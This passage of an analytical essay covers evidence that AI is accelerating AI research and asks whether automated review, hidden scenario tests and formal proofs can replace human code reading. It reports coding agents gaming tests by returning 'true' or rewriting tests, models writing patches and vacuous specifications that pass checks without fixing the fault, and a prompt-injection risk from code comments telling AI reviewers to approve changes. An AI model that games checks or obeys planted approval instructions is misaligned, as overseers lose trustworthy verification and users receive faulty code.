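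That interval leaves out some of the uncertainty. Other reasonable ways to analyse the same scores give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. The estimate also depends on the unreleased models. Mowshowitz notes that one could argue from the public models alone that Anthropic made a single jump with its Mythos model and that the rate of progress hasn't otherwise changed.

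METR's very uncertain guess is that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training was not the cause. Other factors probably contributed in late 2025. AI still can't make major contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, although researchers reported "signs of life".

Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic could remove any non-public information, and it removed more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. The public can see the summary of index scores, but not METR's estimates of progress in algorithms or its reasons for crediting AI with most of the speed-up. METR took no payment for the work, and its staff saw the evidence, so the conclusion still deserves some weight, though the 80% figure deserves less weight than the finding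 that progress sped up.

#### How much faster would researchers have to work?

The 80% guess implies that AI has made Anthropic's researchers many times faster. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why, assuming that AI caused the whole doubling. Models improve through more computing power and better algorithms. Suppose each used to contribute one unit of progress a year. If total progress doubles to four units while computing power still contributes one, algorithms must contribute three, so they must improve three times as fast. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas, so they would have to become more than three times faster to achieve this.

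| What has to speed up | By how much |
|---|---|
| Overall progress | 2-fold |
| Improvement in algorithms | 2- to 3-fold |
| Research labour, if experiments and labour matter equally | 4- to 9-fold (the square of the row above) |
| Research labour today, after the easier ideas have gone | About 10-fold |

Anthropic's staff gave a similar figure in informal polls, saying they worked about 12 times as fast with the latest model. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, calls the 10-fold estimate very uncertain.

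Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, finds such numbers implausible. Tadepalli calculates that even a 7-fold speed-up would mean that Anthropic would rather lose 98% of its researchers than its best AI models. When OpenAI asked its own staff a similar question, the median researcher said they would give up 40% of their team's people, or 30% of its computing power, to use the newest models instead of GPT-5.2. Tadepalli estimates that these answers imply a speed-up of only about 1.3-fold.

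The survey doesn't refute the larger figure, because it covered a different company and compared new models with GPT-5.2 rather than with no AI. But such self-reports are weak evidence when their figures are as far apart as 1.3 and 12.

Tadepalli also suggests that faster growth in computing power for experiments could explain the acceleration instead. METR ruled out faster growth in computing power for training, but not for experiments, and a company has good reason to give its researchers more computing power as they become more productive. In a model Tadepalli borrows from Greenblatt, doubling the growth of computing power for experiments would speed up overall progress 1.24-fold with no extra help from AI. If that explains much of the acceleration, the faster pace will last only as long as Anthropic can keep buying computing power at the higher rate.

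### Could the loop feed itself?

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides the feedback loop into three stages. Better models supply more research labour, more labour increases the total research effort, and more effort produces better models. Progress accelerates only if each cycle brings a bigger improvement than the last.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a 10% improvement in models gives a company 30% more research labour. Because experiments also need computing power, total effort rises by only 10%, which improves the models by another 8%. The next round adds 6.4%, and each later gain is smaller, so the total approaches about 50%. If the same labour raised total effort by 15% and the other stages stayed the same, the second improvement would be 12%, the third would be 14.4%, and progress would keep accelerating.

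The first stage fails if higher scores don't translate into useful research. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, note that benchmarks mostly test software engineering and largely leave out choosing which ideas to pursue. The shortfall on real jobs at OpenAI and Google raises a similar concern. Still, Davidson considers this stage much stronger than before METR's assessment, because about two years' worth of progress on the index seems to have produced a surprisingly large amount of labour.

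At the second stage, the constraint is computing power for experiments. On the most extreme view, extra labour barely helps unless computing power also grows faster. Davidson thinks Anthropic's speed-up counts against this view, although the argument is weaker if Tadepalli is right that computing power for experiments did grow faster. A milder and more plausible limit might take effect only once progress is several times faster than today. Some better algorithms might also work only in very large models, so researchers could not discover them through small experiments. METR saw no sign of a serious bottleneck in the next twelve months, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of several potential bottlenecks.

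The third stage weakens as ideas get harder to find, and faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. According to Cotra, AI would then have to keep adding more labour just to hold progress at its new speed, because companies can't hire people any faster than before. Davidson thinks this stage is a bit stronger than it seemed, since some of the acceleration in late 2025 apparently came from progress becoming easier.

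Davidson concludes that the evidence favours accelerating progress but "could still go either way". Even without a self-sustaining loop, Davidson expects progress to become two to three times as fast if AI takes over AI research. If time horizons doubled twice as fast, the six doublings in the $500,000 example would take 11 months instead of 22.

However, METR's finding at Anthropic is not a good reason to halve the 3.6-month doubling time. That figure already includes most of the progress that public models made in 2026, and it is not much shorter than the 2025 doubling time. The faster pace may appear in public time horizons once Anthropic releases the models that METR saw, or it may be specific to Anthropic or to the index.

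### Forecasts of rapid progress

The boldest forecasts assume that the loop is already working. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, tracks a milestone called the "Automated Coder", the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In April, Kokotajlo, of the group, moved his median date for it from late 2029 to mid-2028 (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*). Time horizons were doubling faster than he had assumed, and Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him enough that he lowered his estimate of the 80% horizon an Automated Coder would need from three years of work to one.

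By November the group expected a more demanding milestone even sooner. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) predict that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" will likely arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. This means a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work will exist before 2028. The biggest single reason for their forecast was METR's assessment, from which they calculated that AI has sped up progress to 1.7 times its normal rate. Under their own most aggressive model, the chance of reaching that speed in November had been less than 4%.

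| Method | Predicted date of a Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| The group's full model, keeping only runs that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 (median) |
| Extending the recent improvement in AI's research judgment | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the research speed-up gained per point on the capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Extending Anthropic's figures on how much research is automated | Late 2027 |
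| Extending staff estimates of their own speed-up | Mid-2028 |

The agreement among these methods is less convincing than it looks, because they all depend on evidence from Anthropic, and one uses the staff reports that Tadepalli disputes. If AI's true contribution is closer to 1.2-fold, most of the methods would give later dates.

These milestones also differ from full delegation because they compare AI alone with people alone. A company could reach either one and still get better software by having people read some of the code.

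The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel changed his mind for partly different reasons. Earlier in 2026, he thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. He had watched AI improve in fields where a program can check the answers, above all mathematics, and concluded that AI research would follow. METR's assessment added evidence that AI was already speeding up that research. The analogy with mathematics is stronger for writing code that passes tests than for choosing research directions, which nobody can score quickly.

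Others expect a longer wait. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at a little under 50%, but would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. Tadepalli doubts that success at AI research would quickly spread to other work, because AI companies would still have to collect data for it. That doubt matters less for code, the work these systems already practise most. In a November debate that Patel (2026) summarises in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance that AI will surpass every human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gave more than 50%. Even Erdil, whose median date for full automation is 2040, does not seem to expect a plateau, and predicts that AI will be able to beat any video game on the Steam store by next year.

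## Why might the gains slow or stop?

Coding progress could well slow before 2030. Companies can't keep raising the share of training they devote to reinforcement learning or multiplying their spending on computing power. Neither limit had caused a clear slowdown by early December 2026. A plateau would probably require several such limits at once, and even then most engineers would not go back to reading code line by line.

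### A boost that can happen only once

Until 2024, companies used nearly all their training compute (computing power) for pretraining. After that, they could expand reinforcement learning much faster than training as a whole by giving it a larger share. Once that share is large, reinforcement learning can grow only as fast as total training compute, which has historically grown three- to fourfold a year.

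The table uses 3.5-fold growth for the total. Its other numbers are invented: reinforcement learning starts at 1% of the total and grows 20-fold a year for as long as possible.

| | Total training compute | Reinforcement learning | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | 100 | 1 | 1% |
| Late 2025 | 350 | 20 | 6% |
| Late 2026 | 1,225 | 400 | 33% |
| Late 2027, at most | 4,288 | 4,288 | 100% |

In the final year, reinforcement learning grows less than 11-fold, even though the company gives up pretraining altogether. If reinforcement learning's share settled at half instead, reinforcement learning would grow about fivefold that year and 3.5-fold a year after that.

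Time horizons grew about threefold a year before 2024, roughly in line with compute, and have grown about tenfold a year since. If reinforcement learning explains the faster growth, horizons should go back to doubling about every seven months once its share of compute stops rising. This reasoning led to a forecast in early 2026 that growth would start to slow that year and return fully to the old pace in 2027.

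In November, Kinniment and colleagues reported a doubling time of 3.6 months, almost the same as the 3.5 months from which that forecast started. But a recent slowdown changes a long-run average only slightly at first. If horizons doubled every 3.5 months for a year and a half and then every seven months for half a year, the average doubling time over the two years would still be only four months.

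Comparing individual models can't show whether progress has slowed. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 320 minutes in November 2025, and the best public models had reached 27 hours a year later. The horizon therefore doubled every 5.1 months, about what a gradual slowdown during 2026 would produce. However, METR changed its tasks in between, and the uncertainty in Opus 4.5's horizon alone means the doubling time could be anywhere from 3.7 to 10 months. The November 2026 data are evidence against an early return to the seven-month pace, but they can't rule out a slowdown that began that autumn.

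The same history also shows how progress could stay fast. Horizons grew tenfold a year while compute kept growing at its usual rate, so companies found a way to get more from each unit of compute, and they may find another. A slowdown also wouldn't undo the gains already made. After two years at the faster pace, horizons are about ten times as long as they would have been at the old pace.

Anthropic's recent speed-up, most of which METR attributes to AI doing research, could just be the effect of large-scale reinforcement learning arriving a year later than at OpenAI. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024) that OpenAI's scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, and that Anthropic's did the same only in late 2025. Each company has sped up once, and if reinforcement learning was the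 cause, Anthropic's speed-up is little evidence that AI is speeding up research. METR is confident that training compute didn't grow faster at Anthropic, but the company could have moved compute from pretraining to reinforcement learning without increasing the total.

If nostalgebraist is right, the pace is less likely to double again. But OpenAI's faster pace has stayed roughly constant since 2024, so the one-time change was a lasting increase in speed. The compute-share argument holds only if that pace slows, which it hasn't visibly done so far.

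Better pretraining could sustain progress as the gains from reinforcement learning run out, but its recent gains may also be a one-off. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), another pseudonymous post, offers a mundane explanation for the sudden fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss. gw suggests that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then solved the problem around March 2026 and could apply two years of accumulated research at once, along with the computing power that had built up in the meantime. gw doesn't claim to know this, but considers it the default explanation.

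Cotra and Denain's trend lines give a rough idea of how fast progress would be after such a catch-up. Loss fell by about 0.04 in the two years before February 2026 and by about 0.12 in the nine months after it. That averages 0.06 a year over the whole period, which is less than half the recent rate but still almost three times the old one. At that rate, loss would take about a year to fall from 0.76 to 0.70, instead of five months.

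Lower loss may also matter less for coding than it seems. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes a METR research note from 5 December on why OpenAI's loss broke its trend while two capability indices did not. METR tentatively suggests that models differ in how well they use additional output, such as the reasoning they write before an answer. If so, a model could be much better at predicting the next token but only somewhat better at finishing a long task.

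### Money, chips and electricity

Once reinforcement learning stops taking a larger share of compute, progress depends more on growth in total compute, which can quickly become expensive even as prices fall. Suppose a company spends $50 billion on compute in 2026 and uses 3.5 times as much compute each year, while the price per unit falls by 30% a year. It would spend $1.8 trillion in 2030. Even if prices halved every year, it would spend about $470 billion. These figures are invented, but they show why few people expect this growth to last far into the 2030s.

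The largest companies are already stretching their finances to pay for the current growth. The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (2026) reports that the boom has pushed Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow, meaning they spend more cash running and expanding their businesses than those businesses bring in. They have to cover the difference with savings, loans or new shares, and both loans and new shares depend on investors' confidence.

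That confidence dropped in the autumn. On 5 November the Nasdaq Composite, an American share index heavy in technology companies, fell 5.5%, to about 12% below its October record (The Next Web, *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*, 2026). Reuters reported that investors worried about financing, the returns on AI spending, and whether the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would slow the construction of data centres (*Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year*, 2026). Lee and Thompson (2026) still list whether AI is a bubble among *The five most important debates in AI right now*, a year after they first collected the arguments about it.

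Slow construction could limit the gains even if funding continues. A company can sign a lease in a few weeks, but chip factories, power plants and grid connections take years to build, and spending more does little to speed them up.

A fall in share prices wouldn't shut down existing data centres, though. The five companies that The Next Web covers have signed leases of up to 30 years, so a cut in new spending would slow the growth of compute only after a delay. Even with a flat budget, the company in the example would get 1.4 times as much compute each year as the year before, because compute prices would keep falling. If horizons grew only that fast, they would still double every 23 months, which is slow enough to keep a lot of code worth reading well into the 2030s.

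People disagree about how closely horizons would follow compute. Mowshowitz quotes a METR employee who believes that a very large part of the recent acceleration in AI research came from using compute more efficiently. Pachocki's chart plots loss against date, so it can't show how far this is true of OpenAI. Raschka would like to see the same models plotted against training compute. If better methods account for most of the fall in loss, limits on spending would slow progress less.

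The timing of the squeeze matters as much as its size. Suppose horizons double every 3.6 months until the end of 2027 and every seven months after that. Code whose failures cost $500,000 each would reach its break-even point in mid-2029, about eight months later than with no slowdown but still before the 2030 bill is due. A financial crisis in 2027 would cause a much longer delay, because it would come before most of the necessary doublings.

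### Qualities that no test measures

A program can check in a second whether a leap-year function gives the right answer for 2000, but it can't easily check whether the agent should have written the function when a standard library already includes one. The problems from that choice appear months later, when two parts of the codebase treat dates differently and a one-hour change takes a day. Even then, nobody can be sure the earlier choice caused the delay.

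Reinforcement learning is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as Newsroom America notes. This is true of how well a program is designed, how easy it is to change later and how useful it is to the people who asked for it. Training could therefore keep raising test scores while these qualities improved slowly, and the published trends would barely show the difference. These qualities would probably still improve, though, since scores on WeirdML, the measure in Epoch AI's comparison that companies hadn't trained for, kept rising at a steady rate.

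Developers can try to turn vague qualities into scores, for example by having a second model grade each attempt against a list of criteria. Random errors in the grades largely cancel out over thousands of attempts, but consistent errors do not. If the grader gives slightly higher grades to code with long comments, the agent will learn to write long comments, whether or not they help. The more training relies on such a grader, the more of the improvement will be in getting high grades rather than in writing better code.

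Another way is to test how easy the code is to change. After an agent writes a program, other agents could each try to add one of ten features, and the first agent's score would depend on how many of the features worked. A program could check this automatically, but eight attempts at one task would require 80 further runs, so the exercise would cost about 11 times as much if each run cost the same. Cheaper models would make that affordable. However, the test would still cover only features the developer had thought of, and real customers ask for others.

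METR's results on code quality and test design suggest that hard-to-score abilities are improving anyway. But a slowdown would be hard to spot. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish, according to Newsroom America.

Not all of these limits give engineers a reason to keep reading code. Reading the code can show that a design is tangled, but it reveals little about whether the program suits its users. People learn that by trying the program or talking to its users.

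### Waiting for experiments

AI can speed up its own development only as far as the slowest step allows. An agent may write the code for an experiment in minutes, but the experiment may run on thousands of chips for weeks.

Suppose a research project takes two weeks of work and three weeks of waiting for results. If AI makes the work ten times as fast, the project takes 3.2 weeks instead of five, a speed-up of 1.56 times. Even if the work took no time, the speed-up would be only 1.67 times. In general, if waiting takes up a share s of the original time and nothing shortens it, the speed-up cannot exceed 1/s.

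The speedup so far also helps show how much more AI can help, because the same formula gives the largest share of time that waiting can have taken. If AI really has doubled the pace of research at Anthropic, waiting can't have taken more than half the time there. If AI has sped up research at OpenAI only 1.3-fold, as Tadepalli estimates from the company's staff survey, waiting could have taken as much as 77% of the time, and OpenAI could already be near the limit of how much AI can speed up its research.

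In practice the ceiling can rise, because researchers with more help can design smaller experiments, stop hopeless ones early and think harder about which to run. Cotra's calculation of how much faster Anthropic's researchers must have become assumes that labour can partly replace compute in this way, and includes no fixed ceiling.

OpenAI's account of its own research supports a mild version of the argument. In September the company reported that its researchers were writing code faster and running more experiments, but that overall progress probably wouldn't speed up as much because research has many potential bottlenecks. People still choose the priorities and judge which results to pursue. The company had also reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It hopes to have an automated AI researcher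 by March 2028.

Erdil, who works at Google DeepMind, makes the broader case for a long wait. In the November debate on Patel's podcast, he traced his disagreement with Kokotajlo to the idea of a "software-only singularity", in which a feedback loop running on fixed compute and a roughly fixed amount of real-world data brings many tenfold gains before it fades. That might mean ten years of progress in six months.

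Erdil thinks the evidence for this is too weak for high confidence and gives it a 10–20% chance over the next three years. If the loop stops early, further progress has to wait for more chips and more data from the world. This helps explain why Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, even though Erdil expects robots to fold laundry at roughly human speed next year.

Kokotajlo replied that companies are close to fully automating AI research, and that this is slightly more likely than not to happen in 2027. He expects today's limitations, including models' need for enormous amounts of data, to "melt away relatively quickly" after that. This assumes that automated researchers can solve the data problem with the data they already have, which is close to the point in dispute. Erdil's caution seems justified, because nobody has yet seen AI research run without people.

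But even if Erdil is right about the loop, his argument is weak evidence about when people will stop reading code. Full automation covers far more than programming, and programming has unusually plentiful data and results that can be scored quickly. A bottleneck in automated research would also only stop progress from speeding up further. Progress would fall below its present pace only if something else weakened, such as the supply of compute or good ideas.

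### A slowdown by choice

AI companies could also slow down deliberately. Pachocki proposed that each developer adopt common limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements, and promise not to cross a limit until it can understand and monitor its models well enough. Kaplan (2026) responded for Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, publishing the company's own loss curve and discussing the weaknesses of loss as a measure.

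Kaplan notes that loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, so a company could stop lowering loss at an agreed level and still improve its coding agents. Something similar happened before 2026, when time horizons grew while loss barely changed. A limit would have to cover reinforcement learning too to produce anything like a plateau in coding.

### What a plateau would do to code reading

Even if several of these limits together stopped models from improving in 2027, the models that companies had already released would still be available, and teams would still have the habits they had formed around them.

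At the company that ordered a doubling of output, a plateau would give reviewers no extra hours. Each would have to handle 31% more pull requests to bring the share with any human review from 68% back to 89%. They would also have to write comments in almost twice as many reviews to restore the old share with comments. Public projects that still review most of their agents' work could keep doing so, and the Claude Code team could keep merging some changes that no person had read.

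Even if models stopped improving, some of the pressure to read less code would continue, because better chips and more efficient software can make the same model cheaper to run and additional automated checks affordable. A financial crisis might raise prices instead, if AI companies had been selling below cost. But if an automated check costs $1 and a human reading costs $100, as in the earlier examples, even a tenfold price rise would bring the check to only $10.

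The harness around a model can also improve, and a plateau might make that easier. When a new model arrives every few months, a team's knowledge of where its agent goes wrong soon becomes outdated. If the model stayed the same for years, the team could record its failures, write tests for the common ones and learn which kinds of change need a person. Phoenix dropped from level 4 to level 2 with the same model on a codebase with poorer checks, which suggests there is a lot of room for such work.

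A team that lets its program become tangled may be betting that next year's agents will untangle it. If those agents never arrive, neither the team nor its tools will be able to change the program safely, and someone will have to read the code. Engineers would have to start reading again first in old systems where the same faults keep coming back.

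## Can automated checks replace a human reader?

Automated checks already catch many bugs that people miss, and they could probably take over the search for bugs in routine code. The main candidates to replace a human reader are automated review, tests of how the program behaves, and formal verification, which is a machine-checked proof that a program has a stated property. These are weaker substitutes where nobody has written down what the program should do, because a check must compare the code with some standard of correct behaviour.

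### What an AI reviewer does

When someone opens a pull request, Anthropic's Code Review sends several agents to search it in parallel for bugs. The agents then re-examine each suspected bug to rule out false alarms, and rank the rest by severity. The author gets a summary comment and notes on the relevant lines. Larger changes get more agents. Anthropic says an average review takes about 20 minutes and costs $15 to $25.

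At $20, such a review is worth buying for a lot of code that doesn't justify paying a person to read it. In the earlier example, 2% of changes hid a silent failure. If the AI reviewer catches a third of those, it pays for itself when a failure costs more than about $3,000. A human reviewer who charges $100 and catches 30% is worth the fee only when a failure costs more than about $16,700.

The reviewer finds something in 84% of changes over 1,000 lines and in 31% of those under 50 lines. Small changes can still be dangerous. In one case it flagged a one-line edit that would have stopped users of a service from logging in, and the engineer admitted that they wouldn't have noticed. Anthropic's headline figures are impressive too, but each leaves out something a team would need to know before dropping human readers:

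| What Anthropic reports | What the figure leaves out |
|---|---|
| The share of pull requests with substantive comments rose from 16% to 54% | How many of the comments pointed out real bugs |
| Engineers mark under 1% of findings as wrong | How many findings they simply ignored |
| The reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past claude.ai incidents | How many of the bugs that people did catch it would have missed |

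The last figure, which Osmani takes from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, is the most useful because it concerns bugs that did real harm. But people had already missed every bug in that sample, so human readers would score zero by design. The figure is good evidence that AI review adds something to human review. To find out whether AI review can replace human review, Anthropic would also have to test it on the bugs that people caught.

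### Do developers follow its advice?

Developers outside Anthropic seem less impressed by AI code review. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) examined 278,790 conversations about specific lines of code in 300 public GitHub projects. Developers adopted 16.6% of the code changes suggested by AI reviewers and 56.5% of those suggested by people. The adopted AI suggestions also added more code and complexity than the adopted human ones.

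*Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) appears to contradict this. It classed about 71% of AI review comments in public Python projects as useful (37,512 of 53,086). However, a comment counted as useful if a person marked the discussion as resolved or said they had dealt with the problem, and developers can close a discussion without changing any code. They can also fix a bug in their own way, which may not count as adopting the suggestion. The true share of useful comments is therefore probably between the two figures.

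Cynthia and colleagues also read 470 discussions in which a developer had replied to an AI reviewer's comment but left it unresolved. Most often, either the AI was wrong or the developer had written the code that way on purpose. In the second case, the AI lacked context more than skill, and a team could make such cases rarer by writing down its decisions where the AI can find them.

Neither study measures missed bugs, and the first has little data on AI review of agent-written code, which matters most here. Only 928 of the 155,397 conversations that an AI reviewer started were about such code, and in 94% of those the agent was reviewing its own work. The data also end in November 2025, so they describe much weaker reviewers than today's.

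A small experiment suggests how much a single AI reviewer can miss. Osmani describes an engineer who ran four AI review products on the same 146 pull requests. Together they flagged 617 places in the code, of which 93.4% were flagged by only one product and none by all four.

Low overlap can mean that each reviewer misses a lot. Suppose two reviewers each find 60 real bugs, and only six are on both lists. Each has found a tenth of the bugs the other found. If they search independently, each probably finds about a tenth of all the bugs, so the program has around 600. This calculation doesn't work for the four products' results, because some of the flagged places must be false alarms or matters of taste. Still, a clean report from one AI reviewer is weak evidence that the code is sound, and a second reviewer from another company is likely to find something new.

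### Crashes and quieter faults

AI has most clearly outdone human readers at finding security bugs. In *Myths in R2Land*, pancake (2026), who maintains radare2, a tool for analysing other programs, describes signing up for a free Anthropic scanner in October. Two weeks later, pancake received 372 vulnerability reports with crash logs and steps for reproducing each problem, and spotted no false positives. Pancake had been checking the program's million-plus lines of code with conventional tools for years, and earlier in 2026 had fixed every bug found with an OpenAI security tool. The Anthropic scanner found bugs that people, the older tools and the rival AI had missed.

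A crash is convenient evidence of a bug because nobody has to decide whether the program was supposed to crash. The leap-year function from the first section never crashes, but it gives the wrong answer for 2000. Programmers call this a logic bug, which means the software breaks a rule about how it should work, often one nobody wrote down. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) explains that logic bugs rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. Anthropic tried four ways of using language models to find these bugs, and the simplest worked best.

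An AI reviewer can thus look for logic bugs as a person does, by reading the code and thinking about what it is for. But it can't confirm a logic bug by making the program crash, so a person or a document has to supply the rule the code is supposed to follow.

### Tests that the agent can't see

A team can run the program and see whether it does what users need instead of reading the code. McCarthy (2026) explains in *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* that StrongDM's AI team bans human code review and relies entirely on this kind of testing.

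Ordinary tests weren't enough. The agents took shortcuts to pass them, such as a function that always returns "true". Agents can also rewrite a test to match faulty code if the test is stored alongside it. The team therefore replaced most of what it expected from tests with three things:

- **Scenarios** are descriptions of something a user wants to get done from start to finish. The team often keeps them outside the codebase, where the coding agent can't tailor its work to them.
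- **Satisfaction** is the score. A language model judges what happened in each run, and the score is the fraction of runs that would probably satisfy the user.
- **Digital twins** are imitations of the outside services that StrongDM's product connects to, including Slack, Jira and Google Drive. Simulated users can work in them all day without hitting usage limits or breaking anything real.

With the twins, the team can run thousands of scenarios an hour. If 3,000 runs in a row succeed, the team can be about 95% confident that fewer than one such run in 1,000 would fail. A human reader couldn't give a figure like that. But the figure applies only to situations the scenarios cover, and only if the judge is right. If no scenario involves a date in 2000, even a million successful runs won't reveal the leap-year bug.

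The twins have a similar weakness. Willison, who visited the team, explains that agents built them from each service's public documentation. An agent that misunderstood how Slack handles a deleted user could build the same mistake into both the twin and the product, and every scenario would pass. The team mainly protects against this by testing each twin against the popular libraries developers use to connect to the real service. Those libraries come from outside the factory, so they are unlikely to contain the same mistakes.

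Willison finds the hidden scenarios fascinating and compares them to hiring an outside team to attack the product, which is expensive but works well. He is surprised that anyone would build security software this way and put off by the cost, since McCarthy recommends spending at least $1,000 a day per engineer on AI. That would pay for ten human readings at the $100 used earlier, although it also covers writing the code. StrongDM's factory shows that a team can build working software without reading the code, but neither account reports how many faults reached customers, so we can't tell how reliable that software is.

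Hidden tests matter even when an agent isn't trying to cheat. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked two leading models from the first half of 2026 to repair six serious security holes. The models often closed only some of the routes an attacker could take, or added fragile code that satisfied the tests without removing the cause. The cases were deliberately hard, and newer models may do better. But a team that only checked whether the tests passed would have wrongly believed many of the holes were closed.

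### What a proof covers

A proof can cover every possible input to a program, whereas a test tries only some. To verify a program formally, someone first writes a specification, a precise mathematical statement of what the program should do. A person or an AI then writes a proof that the program meets it, and a small program called a proof checker examines every step.

Proving code correct suits AI well, because a wrong proof does no harm. Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction* that the checker will reject an invalid proof, and the agent must then try again. He would rather have an AI prove its code correct than have people review it, and he would prefer AI-written code with such a proof to handwritten code.

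Until recently, formal verification was too expensive for most software. seL4, the core of an operating system, has only about 8,700 lines of code, but experts took years to specify and verify it. In October, Anthropic announced in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic worked with Theorem, a company that specialises in such proofs. Claude also found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years.

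The libraries already had fuzz tests, which feed a program huge numbers of semi-random inputs to try to make it crash. Claude's proofs cover 239 of these tests. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs establish that the compiled program will finish normally, with no crash, memory error or failed internal check, for any input under 64 megabytes. This assumes that the computer behaves like the proofs' mathematical model of it. Nobody needs to read the proofs themselves, which are 180 million lines long according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026) and a billion according to Keles's *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (2026).

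Someone does need to read the statement that was proved. Suppose the leap-year function's only fault is that it rejects every year ending in 00. An agent could prove several reassuring things about it:

| Statement | Can an agent prove it? |
|---|---|
| The function never crashes | Yes |
| It accepts exactly those years that are divisible by 4 and don't end in 00 | Yes, but whoever wrote this made the same mistake as the programmer |
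| It gives the right answer for every year that is divisible by 400 but not by 4 | Yes, because there are no such years |
| It accepts exactly those years that are divisible by 4 and don't end in 00, plus those divisible by 400 | No, because it rejects 2000 |

The proofs for the 123 libraries are of the first kind. They rule out a large class of dangerous bugs, but a library could pass and still give wrong answers.

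AI systems do write specifications like the third statement, silly as it looks. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) gives an example that starts from the false claim that if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51. (The right answer is 45.) An AI that translated this into formal mathematics declared x to be a whole number. No whole number makes 3^x equal 5, so the claim had no possible counterexample and could be proved. The paper also cites an agent whose formal statements passed the software's checks 89.5% of the time but matched the intended meaning only 60.5% of the time, and another study in which AI judges missed a quarter of the faulty specifications. Tolmach and Klaus work for a company that sells verification, so they have a reason to stress how hard it is to do well, but the examples are easy to check.

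A proof can also be about the wrong program. If an AI reads the code and writes a simplified model of it, the proof covers only the model. In one benchmark, Claude had to describe how a widely used database keeps its copies consistent. It essentially returned the textbook method, which passed every check but had little to do with the database. The proofs for the 123 libraries largely avoid this problem because they are about the compiled code.

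Formal verification replaces reading the code with reading the specification. This works well for a function that compresses files, where one line can state that decompressing the result must return the original, but poorly for a shopping site, where a complete specification might be as long as the program. A team at level 5 could use proofs for the parts with short specifications and test the rest with scenarios.

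### Monperrus's case against human review

Monperrus thinks these substitutes are already good enough for most changes. His argument rests on three claims, and the evidence for them is uneven.

Monperrus claims that agents can serve every goal of code review more cheaply than people. The lower cost is plausible, given the price of Anthropic's reviewer. His evidence for their quality comes partly from SWE-bench, where the best agents solve more than 80% of the problems. But that benchmark uses tests to decide whether a fix is right, and maintainers in METR's study would have rejected about half of the fixes that passed. He also calls agents' reviews instantaneous and deterministic, but Anthropic's take 20 minutes, and language models don't reliably give the same result for the same input.

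He next claims that having people review AI-written code is a dead end, because they can't keep up and will approve whatever looks plausible. Evidence from the company that ordered a doubling of output supports the first part, since each reviewer's load doubled and written comments became rarer. The second part goes too far, because METR's maintainers found faults in plausible code that had passed its tests. However, they were paid to read it carefully, and an engineer with a long queue may not read as carefully.

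Finally, Monperrus claims that for routine changes, human review now costs more than it is worth, because agents leave fewer and fewer bugs for people to find. This depends on whether agents and people catch the same bugs. Take the earlier example of a $100 reader who catches 30% of silent failures, and add an AI reviewer that catches a third of them:

| Share of the reader's catches that the AI also makes | Faults that only the reader would catch | Reading still pays if a failure costs more than |
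|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | $16,700 |
| A third | 20% | $25,000 |
| Two-thirds | 10% | $50,000 |
| All | 0% | No amount |

For code whose failures cost less than $16,700, Monperrus is right in every row. For payment systems, a team needs to know the overlap as well as the AI's catch rate, and Monperrus himself lists a controlled comparison of agents and human reviewers as research still to be done.

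One objection is that an AI reviewer will silently approve something it doesn't understand. He replies that teams should use several independent reviewers and train them to admit uncertainty. Another is that agents can't judge a program's overall structure. He replies that human reviewers rarely do so either, and that design documents are a better place for it. The Microsoft study gives him some support, since small improvements were the largest category of comments.

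Someone could sabotage a project by submitting code with a comment that instructs any AI reviewer to approve it. Monperrus acknowledges that nobody has fully solved this problem and that it doesn't exist for human reviewers. Adding more AI reviewers may not help much, because they would all read the same comment. A team that accepts code only from its own agents is at less risk than a public project that accepts it from strangers, but its agents may still copy text from outside.

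### When the author and the reviewer make the same mistake

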